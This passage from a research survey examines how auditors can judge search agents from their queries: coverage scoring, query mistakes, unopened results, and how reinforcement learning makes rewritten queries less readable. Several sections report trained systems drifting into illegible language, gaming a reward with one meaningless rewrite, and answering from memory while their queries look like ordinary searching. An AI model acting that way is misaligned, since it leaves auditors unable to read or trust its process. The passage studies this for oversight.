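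Scoring against these lists can still undervalue a good search. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), a page counts as evidence only if it is on the question's list, however relevant it looks. *CRISP* (2026) treats a step as critical only if its results include a listed page. A search that ruled out a promising candidate could be very useful to the agent and to an auditor without counting under either rule.

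Recall also doesn't measure whether the retrieved facts connect. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agent has to identify the Burmese king who reigned from 1171 to 1174, then his father, then the father's dynasty. The agent retrieved evidence that Naratheinkha was the king and that Narathu belonged to the Pagan dynasty, but none that Narathu was Naratheinkha's father.

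Simple coverage gives the agent two thirds of the marks. A stricter version credits a step only when the agent has also found evidence for the steps it depends on, so the agent gets one third. The stricter score is more useful to an auditor because it exposes the missing link, but simple coverage was the better training signal. When Huang and colleagues rewarded individual searches, average answer F1 was 54.34 with simple coverage and 52.96 with the stricter version, compared with 51.25 when they rewarded only the final answer.

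*ABSeeker* (2026) goes further and scores every step, including the agent's reasoning, against a set of clues to the answer. A step normally starts with 1.0 point. In one failed run, step 22 got 1.8 because the agent found the ingredient ceramides and linked it to the skincare brand CeraVe. Step 56 got 0.2 because the agent abandoned its evidence for CeraVe and returned to a wrong candidate. A developer can see from these scores where the run went wrong. Without them, the query at step 56 might have looked like an ordinary change of direction.

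### Reference-step coverage in PrimeSeeker

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PrimeSeeker*, write each question together with a list of facts that a successful search should establish. One of their questions describes a 17th-century play in which a character forces two others to perform a temporary marriage ceremony. It asks on which island a similar ceremony was recorded in the late 1600s. The list has four reference steps:

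1. The play is *The Witch*.
2. In it, Antonio forces Francisca and Aberzanes to perform a handfast ceremony.
3. Later Scottish tradition associated handfasting with temporary marriage.
4. A late 17th-century account records the custom on the Isle of Skye.

A language model acting as auditor reads the full trajectory and decides which steps the agent has covered. The main evidence is the search results and page contents. The agent's reasoning counts only when it accurately reports something the agent retrieved earlier. A search query never counts as evidence, and neither does the final answer on its own.

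Under this rule, an agent that searched for "handfasting Isle of Skye" would get no credit for the island until a page confirmed it. The Eiffel 65 oracle instead treated a query that named the answer as the ideal search.

Peng and colleagues used coverage as a training reward. On top of its reward for a correct answer, the agent earned 0.10 for each intermediate step and 0.20 for the last step, which supports the answer, up to a total of 0.50. The last step counted only if the final answer was right, so an agent that covered the first three steps but gave the wrong answer would get 0.30. This improved accuracy on four of five benchmarks compared with rewarding correct answers alone. Accuracy rose from 32.8% to 39.2% on the English BrowseComp questions but fell from 47.5% to 42.3% on the Chinese ones.

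Coverage lets an auditor check each link in the argument. If an agent named Skye without ever finding the historical account, its answer would be correct but part of its support would be missing. Coverage would show that gap, but neither exact match with an oracle query nor the final score would.

One weakness is that the same Qwen3 model wrote the questions, judged the coverage and marked the answers, so its errors could carry over from one task to the next. The list also leaves out some valid routes, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who already knew about handfasting could go straight to Scottish sources and find the account from Skye without identifying the play. The answer would be correct and well supported, but the search would cover only two of the four steps.

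Like an oracle query, a list of reference steps has to come from someone who already knows the answer. Developers can use one to test an agent before they release it, but a person who asks the agent a new question has no such list and has to judge the search from its record.

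## Which mistakes can a reader see in the queries?

How easily a person can spot a mistake from the record alone depends on the kind of mistake.

Qi and colleagues described three kinds of mistakes in GoldEn Retriever's queries. A query can name the wrong thing, leave out useful words, or use a name that many pages share. They gave examples of each but didn't count how often each happens.

### The wrong name

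One question was how many citizens live in the city that has Yau Ma Tei North as a district. GoldEn Retriever correctly searched for "Yau Ma Tei North" first, but its second query was "Yau Tsim Mong District of Hong Kong" instead of the oracle query, "Hong Kong". According to Qi and colleagues, the generator sometimes picks the wrong name when the retrieved pages mention several.

The mistake in the second query is easy to spot when the query is read next to the question, even for someone who knows nothing about Hong Kong, because the question asks about a city and the query names a district. By itself, the query looks correct, since it names a real place and includes the words "Hong Kong".

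The mistake could have made the answer badly wrong, since the district has a few hundred thousand residents and Hong Kong has more than seven million. It could also have done no harm, because the query contains the titles of both pages and the search engine favours title matches. An auditor would need to see the search results to know whether they still included Hong Kong's page.

The mistake in this example is fairly easy to spot because the query names the wrong kind of thing. If the system had searched for the wrong actress from *Kiss and Tell*, an auditor couldn't tell from the question alone. They would have to check the film's page from the first search to see who played Corliss Archer.

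Sometimes even that page doesn't show whether a query is right. The question about *Alpha and Omega* asks which video game character the film's voice actress also voiced, and GoldEn Retriever correctly searched for "Hayden Panettiere". But Christina Ricci is in the film too, so a query for her would look just as good, even to an auditor who had read the film's page. The auditor would have to find out which actress the question's writer meant.

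### Too few words

For a question about a song by three musicians, the generator's first query was "Jeffrey Jey", while the oracle query was "group consisting of Jeffrey Jey, Maurizio Lobina and Gabry Ponte". Qi and colleagues found that the generator tends to prefer short names and lose useful information.

The query that is too short looks as specific as the good queries "Scott Parkin" and "Ernest Cline", because it is also a person's full name. A reader can tell that it is too short only by checking the question, which contains two more names the query could have included.

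The missing names may have mattered. A page about Jey would probably lead to Eiffel 65, the right group, but it might also lead to Bloom 06, a later duo of Jey and Lobina. Ponte's name distinguishes the two groups.

The next query, "Gabry Ponte and released on 15 January 1999", comes word for word from the question, so the system used nothing from the five pages it had just retrieved. Either the first search found nothing helpful or the generator ignored what it found. An auditor could tell which by reading the results.

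### Shared names

Qi and colleagues found that searches often have trouble with a name shared by many Wikipedia pages. Their example is *House Rules*, a 2003 television series that has the same title as other television series and a novel. The query "House Rules" would be easy to read, and someone who had heard of only one *House Rules* would have no reason to doubt it. The problem would appear in the results, which would list pages about other things with that name.

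In their other example, The Harmon, the query avoids the problem. The question is which company started the development that included this building, and the system searched for "highrise building, The Harmon". This matched the oracle query exactly, and the next query, "CityCenter", was also right. The words "highrise building" make the query look a little clumsy, but they help the search engine find the right Harmon. An auditor who judged queries by how natural they sound could easily prefer a query that works less well.

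Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need*, measured how much such extra words help. Of 144,523 AI papers with a short name before a colon in the title, 28,152 share that name with at least one other, and 148 are called PRISM. For 1,400 papers with shared names, they tested whether a search could pick out the right paper from those with the same name. BM25 ranked it first 30.8% of the time when the query was only the name, and 70.6% when it also had three words from the paper's abstract. Adding "cytoplasmic", "perinuclear" and "lymphoblastic" was enough to find one PRISM paper, about images of cells, among all 148.

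Extra words in a query are less useful when papers share a topic as well as a name. Two papers called AutoInit both describe ways to set a neural network's starting weights. Ning and colleagues searched for one of them with "AutoInit exploding initialization vanishing", and BM25 ranked the other one first. An auditor would see a specific query and a top result with the right name and topic. To notice the mistake, they would have to know how the two methods differ.

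None of these queries looks wrong by itself. The table shows the least that an auditor would need in order to catch each mistake:

| Mistake | Example | What the auditor needs besides the query |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong kind of thing | "Yau Tsim Mong District of Hong Kong" | The question |
| Wrong person of the right kind | Another actress from *Kiss and Tell* | The question and the earlier results, or outside knowledge if several people fit |
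| Too few words | "Jeffrey Jey" | The question |
| Shared name | "House Rules" | The question and the results of that search |
| Shared name and topic | "AutoInit exploding initialization vanishing" | Outside knowledge of both papers |

The auditor is often the person who asked the question, so the first and third mistakes should be the easiest to catch. But the auditor always needs the search results to tell whether a poor query affected the answer.

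### The agent finds the right page but doesn't open it

Other failures happen after a good query. A search agent usually gets a list of results and has to decide which ones to open. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (Li and Zhao, 2026) measured how often an agent had the right paper in its results but never opened it.

They used 540 questions that each describe a single scientific paper. During each run they recorded the agent's searches, the results it received and its attempts to look for evidence inside a paper. Afterwards they checked where the right paper appeared in this record. They call the method decision-checkpoint auditing. In one condition they told the agent to use the full question as its query every time, and in another they told it to write short keyword queries:

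| Outcome | Full question | Keyword queries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 96 | 133 |
| Wrong, right paper never in the results | 333 | 64 |
| Wrong, right paper in the results but not opened | 67 | 277 |
| Wrong, right paper opened | 44 | 66 |

Keyword queries found the right paper for 476 questions instead of 207, but accuracy rose only from 17.8% to 24.6% because most of the failures moved to a later stage. With keyword queries, 343 of the 407 wrong answers (84%) came after at least one search had found the right paper, so an auditor looking for a failed query would usually miss the cause of the error.

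For 175 questions, the right paper first appeared among the top five results, but the agent never opened it in 83 of these cases. Across all questions, the agent gave only eight correct answers without opening the right paper, so at least 75 of the 83 cases ended in a wrong answer.

Making the agent read more did not improve its accuracy in a test by Li and Zhao. They required it to look inside at least one unread paper, if there was one, before it could search again or answer. The agent made 27.4% more attempts to find evidence inside papers, but accuracy stayed at 24.6% because it gained 60 correct answers and lost 60 others. Only 22 of the 1,720 attempts that the rule forced were on the right paper, so the harder problem seems to be choosing which paper to open.

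The rates probably don't carry over to ordinary web search. Li and Zhao made sure their collection contained the full text of the right papers, which made the papers easier to find. They also ran each condition only once, so some of the gains and losses may be due to chance.

To catch this kind of failure, an auditor needs the results, a list of what the agent opened, and some idea of which paper was right. Researchers with an answer key have all three. An ordinary user would see a long list of unopened papers, which any search produces.

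Where failures happen also depends on the task. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts wrong answers in a similar way for two search methods. On BrowseComp-Plus, no gold page appeared in the agent's results for 42.7% to 46.5% of all questions. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the most common failure was that the agent opened a gold page but still answered wrongly, which happened on 48.2% to 60.1% of questions.

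Those last figures are somewhat too high as a measure of how often the queries were fine. A question was put in this group if the system opened at least one gold page, so a bad second query could still have caused the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues also required an exact match with the expected answer, so some of the "wrong" answers may only have been worded differently.

### The right passage doesn't reach the model

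Many systems give the model only a selected passage from each page, and that passage can leave out the part that matters. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Programmatic Search Agents*, call this the evidence-delivery gap.

Researchers studied an agent on BrowseComp-Plus whose search tool retrieved pages, ranked them and returned one passage from each page it kept. Language models marked passages in the dataset's supporting pages if they supported the answer or one of the clues in the question. This gave 370 passages from 92 questions, and all 370 had reached the step where the tool chooses what to return. The agent received 41.4% of them straight away and 15.9% after a later search. It never received the other 42.7%.

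Missing a passage doesn't always matter, since another passage may contain the same fact. So Qian and colleagues also tested the effect of giving the agent the missing text. They took 30 runs in which a search had supporting passages available but returned none of them. They restarted each run from that point twice, once with the original results and once with a supporting passage from the same page swapped in. The query and the retrieved pages stayed the same.

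The agent answered 63.3% of the 30 questions correctly with the original results and 80.0% with the swapped passages, a gain of five questions. All of the gain came from one of the two groups of questions. The swap didn't change accuracy in another 25 runs, where the search had already returned some of the supporting passages. So the effect on answers is uncertain.

Swapping the passages had a clearer effect on later searches. In the 30 runs, the agent decided to search again an average of 10.7 times with the original results and 3.9 times with the swapped passages. The number fell in both groups.

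This could easily mislead an auditor. The trace would show a good query followed by about ten more rounds of searching, as if the agent had missed something obvious. An auditor who opened the page from the first search would find the evidence there and probably conclude that the model had misread it. They could find the real cause only if the record included the exact text the model received, as well as the queries and links.

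Models also miss evidence they have received. In a quarter of the 1,243 failed runs that Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected for *SearchAuditor*, the correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text.

### Would free-form queries remove these mistakes?

Qi and colleagues blamed two restrictions, copying single spans and running a fixed number of searches, for the trouble with shared names and for the oracle query that gave away the answer to the Eiffel 65 question. Today's agents have neither restriction, so these mistakes might seem to no longer occur.

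The explanation works best when several things share a name. A system that writes freely can search for "House Rules 2003 TV series" even if those words never appear together. It can also search again, as Qi and colleagues let IRRR do until it found an answer. More searches also help the auditor, because a second query that repeats the first with extra words suggests that the first one went wrong.

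Still, extra words don't completely solve the problem of shared names. When Ning and colleagues searched their whole collection with a name and three more words, BM25 ranked the right paper first for 85.1% of papers with unique names, but for only 59.4% of similar papers with shared names.

The copying rule doesn't explain the other two mistakes, because GoldEn Retriever could have copied both of the better queries. The phrase with all three musicians is in the question, and "Hong Kong" is part of the query the system produced. The generator selected poor spans, and Qi and colleagues suggested that a more powerful generator might help with wrong names.

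More powerful models still confuse names. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested five language models on office tasks with confusing names, such as emailing Alex when there was more than one Alex. The models always chose the right tool, but with ordinary methods they acted on the wrong person, document or other item in 24% to 26% of runs. These weren't search tasks, and the researchers designed them to be difficult, so the rate is weak evidence about search agents. More relevantly, Liang and colleagues found that the main cause of 11.3% of their failed search runs was that the agent attached a fact to the wrong person, thing or relationship.

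Free-form queries can make a wrong name easier to notice. A system like IRCoT might search with a sentence saying that Yau Ma Tei North is a district of the city of Yau Tsim Mong, and an auditor could check that claim.

Queries with too little information are also still common. *QREF* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 300 runs by WebSailor, an agent that often sends several queries at once. GPT-4.1 judged 1,992 groups of queries and found that in 47.04% of them, the queries left out a clue the agent already had, were too broad, or repeated each other with slightly different wording. Each fault appeared in more than a fifth of the groups.

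This study also provides some evidence that people can see such faults. Three human raters labeled 100 of the groups, and their agreement on the three faults ranged from 0.67 to 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4.1's labels mostly matched theirs. But GPT-4.1 had the question and the agent's reasoning as well as the queries, so its labels don't show how much a reader could tell from the queries alone. It also judged the queries as a search strategy, without checking whether the results contained the answer.

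Runs with no faulty groups gave the correct answer 26.8% of the time, compared with 6.2% for the other runs. Some of this difference may arise because some questions are harder, and harder questions lead to more searches, which create more chances for a fault.

Fixing the faults gives better evidence that they matter. Chen and colleagues trained a model to rewrite WebSailor's queries before they reached the search engine, and the share of groups that were too broad fell by 95%. With the full system, WebSailor's success rate on four benchmarks rose by about a third on average. The full system also filtered out irrelevant search results, so we can't attribute the whole gain to better queries.

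## Do queries stay readable when a system is trained only for results?

GoldEn Retriever sometimes chooses poor queries, but a person wrote every word in them, because the system copies text from the question or from Wikipedia. When a system writes its own queries instead, whether they stay readable depends on its training, and developers often use reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

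In the simplest case, the system writes a query q for a question q₀ and gets back an answer, f(q). The reward R depends on how well this answer matches the correct one. Training tries to raise the average reward:

E[ R(f(q)) ], where q is drawn from π(q | q₀)

Here π is the probability that the system writes each possible query. A query's wording affects the reward only through the answer. A garbled query gets the same reward as a clear one if both lead to the same answer, and if the garbled one works slightly better, training makes it more likely.

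### Active Question Answering

In *Ask the Right Questions*, Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017) trained a system called Active Question Answering only for results. It rewrites a question and passes it to a separate model, BiDAF, which picks an answer out of snippets from Google's search results. The system is a good test of what happens to the wording when only the answer counts, although it doesn't do multi-step retrieval. The snippets stay the same, and every rewrite is a version of one question.

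The questions came from SearchQA, a dataset of more than 140,000 clues from the *Jeopardy!* quiz show. SearchQA puts the clues in lower case and leaves out common words, so they look like keyword searches even before the system rewrites them.

The rewriting model was first trained on examples, which is called supervised training. It learned to translate between six languages using United Nations documents, then to paraphrase English questions. Buck and colleagues then trained it with policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries out rewrites and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The reward was the F1 score of BiDAF's answer.

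Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent*, examined the results. One of their clues has the answer Leo Tolstoy:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| *Jeopardy!* clue | Gandhi was deeply influenced by this count who wrote "War and Peace" |
| SearchQA's version, before any rewriting | gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace |
| Rewrite after supervised training | Who influenced count wrote war? |
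| Rewrite after reinforcement learning | What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace? |

The supervised rewrite is nearly a normal question, but it leaves out Gandhi and seems to be about who influenced the count. After reinforcement learning, the rewrite includes Gandhi again, but its grammar is broken.

This example is typical. Across about 12,000 questions, 99.8% of the system's top rewrites began with "What is name". Only nine rewrites began that way after supervised training, and none of the original questions did. Buck and colleagues suspected that the phrase became common because nearly every answer is a name of some kind.

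The least readable version got the best answers on the test questions:

| Text sent to BiDAF | Answer F1 |
|---|---|
| SearchQA's version | 34.6 |
| Rewrite after supervised training | 31.0 |
| Rewrite after reinforcement learning | 36.8 |

The gain over the original questions was only 2.2 points. The full system scored much higher, at 45.6, because it sent 20 rewrites of each question and used another network to choose among the answers. But the same procedure with the supervised rewrites reached 42.9, so most of the improvement came from trying many versions and didn't require the strange language.

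### Why the strange wording worked

Buck and colleagues concluded that the system had rediscovered two old techniques from search engines.

Active Question Answering used a form of term weighting, which makes some words count for more, as BM25 does for rare words. It could send only text, so it repeated words. The average word appeared 1.2 times in a rewrite, compared with 1.03 times in the original. BiDAF works partly by matching words in the question to words in the snippets, so writing "gandhi" twice gives it two chances to make the match. The rewrites also used more words that few snippets contain.

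The other is stemming, which reduces a word to a basic form to match more variants. This is probably why "influenced" became "influence". The system also tended to use singular nouns rather than plurals, and it sometimes produced made-up words, such as "densey" for "dense". BiDAF processes words partly letter by letter, so it can still use "densey". A keyword engine like BM25 would find almost nothing for such a word, so training with one would rarely reward made-up words.

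Buck and colleagues called the system's strategies "somewhat interpretable". That description is fair for a specialist who has studied thousands of rewrites, but it doesn't much help someone auditing a single answer. An auditor who saw only the last version of the Gandhi question could guess the topic but not whether the system was looking for someone who influenced Gandhi or someone Gandhi influenced.

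Buck and colleagues found that the system could even learn to send the same meaningless rewrite for every question and still score fairly well, because BiDAF is good at guessing likely answers. They usually prevented this by adding a term that favours variety to the training objective.

### Keeping the rewrites fluent

Chen, Yu and Wang (2021), in *Exploring Fluent Query Reformulations with Text-to-Text Transformers and Reinforcement Learning*, wanted rewrites that the investment company Vanguard could show to its customers. They first tried to change how Active Question Answering learned. One method penalised repeated words, but it neither reduced repetition as they had hoped nor improved the answers. Another added a reward for fluency:

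R_f = 1 / (1 + H)

H is the average of −log p over the words of the rewrite, where p is the probability the model gave to each word. Predictable text therefore scores close to 1. The probabilities seem to come from the rewriting model itself. This may be a weakness, because a model that has come to give each word of "What is name" a probability near 1 would score well for writing it.

With this reward and a change to the learning algorithm, the system's answers were almost as good as before, but the language was no better. One rewrite about a Jackie Chan film ended with "chan old west is it made from the is it".

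Starting from a better language model sped up learning. Chen and colleagues took T5, already trained on a large amount of text, and taught it to paraphrase and tidy up questions before reinforcement learning. It learned almost three times as fast as Active Question Answering, and its best answer F1 was about 0.37, compared with 0.38 for Active Question Answering.

One comparison used a clue about a 1909 Nobel Prize winner who failed the entrance exams at the University of Bologna. Before reinforcement learning, T5 rewrote the clue as a fluent question that began "How to prove that" and moved the university to "Bosnia and Herzegovina, Italy". Afterwards, it wrote a clumsier question that matched the clue: "What 1909 nobel prize winner failed entrance exams univ bologna, italy?"

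Chen and colleagues also trained a model on human ratings to score how well formed a question is, from 0 to 1. After reinforcement learning, T5's rewrites averaged 0.11, and 71% of them scored zero. SearchQA's own text averaged 0.03, and real queries from the company's records averaged 0.50. Reinforcement learning made the rewrites less well formed in both systems.

The more readable system scored only about one point lower in F1. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of readability, though, because the two systems used different language models. When T5 was trained for too long, its answers to new questions got worse and its rewrites became more repetitive.

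### Language drift in newer models

Developers now use similar training on much larger models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward depends on something a program can check, such as whether the final answer is correct. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied whether this makes a model's reasoning text less like human language, a change they call language drift. They define it as

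LD(π) = E_x[ KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

For a prompt x, P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write, and π is the model's distribution. The KL divergence is large when the model gives very little probability to things people would write.

Sullivan and Koller proved that supervised training on a fixed set of examples puts an upper limit on drift and that RLVR doesn't. Under RLVR, a model that writes the least human-like reasoning possible still earns the full reward if its answer is right. This shows that RLVR allows drift, but not that drift will happen.

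They also proved that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This doesn't show that keeping queries readable must lower the reward, because the definition of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. Even a model that reasoned in perfect English would have infinite drift if it never gave a wrong answer, because people sometimes do. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this proof can come entirely from the answers, though they argue that it still counts as a change in language.

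Their experiments are more informative. They trained three small language models on school maths problems, using supervised training and RLVR separately. They then showed other language models part of each model's reasoning, without the problem, and asked them to predict the answer. Reasoning from the Llama and Gemma models was harder to follow after RLVR than after supervised training, but there was almost no difference for the Qwen model.

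Qwen could already solve many of the problems, while the other two models could solve very few. Sullivan and Koller concluded that drift happens when a model has to learn something new. Three models are weak evidence for this, and no people judged the text.

Queries may drift less from ordinary language than reasoning does. Only the model has to use its reasoning, but a query has to find pages that people wrote, so most of its words should stay ordinary. This doesn't keep the grammar ordinary, as Active Question Answering shows.

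### What trained search agents write

In *A Picture of Agentic Search*, Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) collected queries from Search-R1 and AutoRefine, two agents that learned to search through reinforcement learning. Search-R1 was rewarded for exactly matching the correct answer, which is close to the training that ruined the language of Active Question Answering. But Pezzuti and colleagues said that agents "typically are good writers", and a spellchecker found mistakes in only 5% of the agents' queries, compared with about 16% of the original questions.

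The agents probably write better because they started from much stronger language models, as T5 did on a smaller scale. But a spellchecker is a weak test of readability. For a clue about limericks, Active Question Answering generated "What is name is name humorous poem poem bear city city?", which has no spelling mistakes.

Pezzuti and colleagues also found that question words such as "who" and "where" were 25% to 50% less common in the agents' queries, and that the agents reused more of their words. The researchers didn't compare these queries with ones the same models wrote before reinforcement learning, so the training may not be the cause.

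Other agents write queries in fragments. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) gave BrowseComp-Plus questions to two models whose developers had trained them to search the web. One query was `"90+7" attendance 61700`. A football fan might recognise "90+7" as the seventh minute of added time, but the query leaves out what the agent wanted to find.

Meng and colleagues had a language model turn such queries into full questions. From `"61,880" football attendance`, it produced "What is the football attendance number 61,880?" When it could also read the agent's reasoning, it produced "What football match had an attendance of 61,880?", which was what the agent wanted to know. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had misread a query that it wrote itself. A person without the reasoning could easily make the same mistake.

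They then searched with the rewritten questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with BM25 and two search systems that use neural networks:

| Search system | Agent's own query | Question from the query alone | Question from the query and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 57.2 | 57.8 | 55.7 |
| SPLADE-v3 | 51.6 | 51.0 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-Embed-8B | 41.7 | 40.4 | 45.9 |

The clearest questions improved accuracy by about four points with both neural systems, probably because those systems were trained on full questions. With BM25, the clearest questions lowered accuracy slightly and reduced recall from 61.6% to 58.3%. Training for results could therefore push an agent towards fragments or full questions, depending on its search system.

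Developers also influence the style directly. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* instructs its agent to prefer short keyword searches to long natural-language ones and to give a specific reason of under 100 words with every search. That reason could give an auditor the purpose that the keywords leave out. In *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, Wang and colleagues had agents combine terms with AND, OR and NOT, limit them to parts of a page such as the title, and use an asterisk to match any word ending. A librarian could read these queries easily, but many other people would struggle to.

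### Has anyone measured readability?

There seems to be no published study in which people rated the readability of queries from trained search agents. The human raters in *QREF* looked for search faults, such as queries that were too broad, but a readable query can also be too broad.

*Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026) describes a scale that could measure readability, running from "keyword dump" through natural phrasing to over-formal writing, though its purpose is to check queries for a test of search engines. The "query drift" in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) measures how far the meaning changes between an agent's first and last queries, rather than whether they stay readable.

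Developers don't seem to reward readability either. The agent in *DR Tulu* (2025) earns credit for making up to three searches and for putting a query between the right tags, no matter how readable the query is. *SmartSearch* (2026) rewards the quality of individual queries and reports scores more than 7% higher than those of other methods that reward intermediate steps, but these scores measure whether the final answers are correct.

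Researchers could run a fairly simple, direct test of whether reinforcement learning makes queries harder to understand. They would show people queries that the same model wrote before and after training, along with the original question, and ask what each search was meant to find. They would then compare the answers with the agent's reasoning, although that reasoning may not always give the real purpose of a search.

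## Do the queries show where the answer came from?

A query can be easy to read and match exactly what the system searched for, even when the answer comes from somewhere else. In that case, the query doesn't show where the answer came from.

*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) describes how an agent answered a HotpotQA question asking for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor, who passed bills to help with global warming. The first search returned a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle. The agent put her name in its next query, which retrieved a passage that gave her party.

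As in the *Ready Player One* example, a model that already knew Lingle was a Republican could have sent the same two queries. A model that was only guessing could have sent them too, and it would have had about an even chance of naming the right party, because nearly all US governors are Democrats or Republicans.

### How often is memory enough?

*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tested 11 systems on 200 HotpotQA questions without letting them search. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning setting, answered 68.5% correctly. It scored 88.6% on comparison questions, which often have only two possible answers, and 62.8% on bridge questions, which are harder to guess.

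A system that can answer without searching may still rely on the results when it does search. To test this, Rousseau and colleagues replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote one document for each query. In one condition, they told this model to put severe factual errors in every document. GPT-5 mini at its medium setting still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 65.5% when it couldn't search.

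A false document might occasionally have contained a useful detail, but most of those correct answers must have come from memory or guesswork. An auditor who read only the queries would have seen an ordinary search.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports three tests of the same problem on harder questions. BrowseComp questions combine obscure clues and can take a person hours to answer. In the first test, the researchers removed all search tools and gave each model four attempts at each question. MiniMax M2.5 had the best result on BrowseComp, at 44.5%.

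This figure overstates how often the model knew the answer, because a question counted as answered if any of the four attempts was right, and the prompt told the models to make their best guess when unsure. Other models do much worse. None of the systems that Rousseau and colleagues tested without search scored above 2% on BrowseComp-Plus, which takes its questions from BrowseComp.

### What happens when the evidence is missing?

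In the second test, the agents could search BrowseComp-Plus as usual, but the researchers had removed every document that supported the correct answers. The remaining pages were irrelevant or only looked useful. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly in at least one of four attempts:

| Model | No search tools | Search without the supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
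| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 |

All six models did worse with a search engine that couldn't help them than with no search engine. The researchers concluded that agents guess from memory and use search mainly to confirm the guess, so they go wrong when they find no confirmation.

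The results fit that explanation, but they also show that the searches affected the answers. If the agents had answered from memory and ignored what they found, removing the documents would have made no difference. Even when an agent recalls an answer from memory, the search results seem to affect whether it keeps that answer.

The instructions may explain some of the fall. The prompt for answering without tools encouraged guessing, while the default search prompt included instructions to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent would have been following those search instructions if it declined to give a right answer that it recalled but found nothing to support. The scores don't separate these refusals from wrong answers, so a fairer comparison would use the same instructions with and without search.

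### Where did the words in the query come from?

In the third test, the researchers traced where the key information in each query first appeared. They called a query model-originated if the information first appeared in the agent's own reasoning, and retrieval-originated if it first appeared in the search results.

More than half of every model's queries were model-originated. The share rose during a run and passed 60% in the later rounds, even though the agent had more retrieved text to draw on by then.

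An auditor with the full trajectory can apply much the same test by hand:

1. Mark the names, dates and other specific terms in the query that aren't in the original question.
2. Look for each one in the results and pages that the agent received before it wrote the query.
3. If a term isn't there, look for it in the agent's earlier reasoning.

In the Hawaii example, "Linda Lingle" is in the first set of results, so the agent probably took her name from there for the second query. If her name had been in the first query, it would have come from the model, because the agent hadn't retrieved anything yet. An auditor can check only the first query this way from the query trace alone. For later queries, they need the results or have to rerun the searches.

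In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) studied 14.44 million searches that outside agents had sent to a research search engine, and reran queries to recover the results. On average, 54% of the new words in a query appeared in results from earlier in the same session.

The other 46% didn't necessarily come from memory. The logs contained neither the user's question nor the agent's reasoning, so a new word could have come from the question or been a synonym for something on a page. This result doesn't contradict *LiveBrowseComp*'s, because Ning and colleagues counted individual words, while *LiveBrowseComp* classified whole queries by their key information.

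A matching word is also weak evidence that the agent took it from the page. A model whose training data included Lingle's name could have written it even if the first search had not returned it. A better test is to remove the passage and see whether the query changes.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran this kind of test on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. They deleted one document that the agent had read, reran the search from that point, and repeated this for every document. They measured the effect on the next query as

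Δ = nDCG@10(original next query) − nDCG@10(next query after the deletion)

Here nDCG@10 is a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the gold documents rank near the top of the first ten results. A positive difference means the deleted document had helped the agent write a better query. They combined this difference with the effects on the final answer and the number of steps.

By this combined measure, 35.7% of the documents helped the agent but didn't help a model that saw only the question and that document. The passage that names Lingle is typical, since it doesn't include her party but gives the agent a name to search for. This is good evidence for the original claim about readable queries, because a name in a query can be the visible result of something the system read.

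The test is less informative when nothing changes, because the name may have come from the model's training or from another of the up to ten documents the agent received at a time. The agent ran on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which probably contains less knowledge than the models in *LiveBrowseComp* and so needs the search results more.

A query and the answer can also have different origins. An agent might think of five candidates, search for each one and find that the pages rule out four. All five queries would be model-originated, but the answer would come from the evidence.

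*LiveBrowseComp* therefore also measured whether agents used supporting evidence after they found it. Evidence counted as used if it appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rate ranged from 24.7% for GLM-5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2. These figures may be somewhat too low, because an agent has little reason to mention a page that repeats what it already knows, and some evidence may become useful only later.

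### A wrong answer planted in the conversation

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested what happens when an agent starts with a wrong answer. They used a wrong answer the model had given without searching or, if it had given no wrong answer, took one from a similar question. They then asked the question again and added a reply, written as if by the agent, that gave this answer as its best guess but said it wasn't sure. The agent could then search for up to 20 rounds.

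They compared these runs with runs that had no hint and runs that had the correct answer as a hint. The table shows the results as percentages, with 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions in each row:

| Agent | Hint | Gave the planted wrong answer | Correct | Opened a gold page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | None | 2 | 29 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5 | Wrong | 10 | 26 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5 | Correct | 2 | 46 | 38 |
| Nemotron | None | 3 | 13 | 9 |
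| Nemotron | Wrong | 21 | 19 | 14 |
| Nemotron | Correct | 1 | 34 | 12 |

The wrong hint made both agents more likely to give the planted answer. To see whether it had also changed what they found, Pagadala and colleagues compared the first 50 pages from each run using the Jaccard distance:

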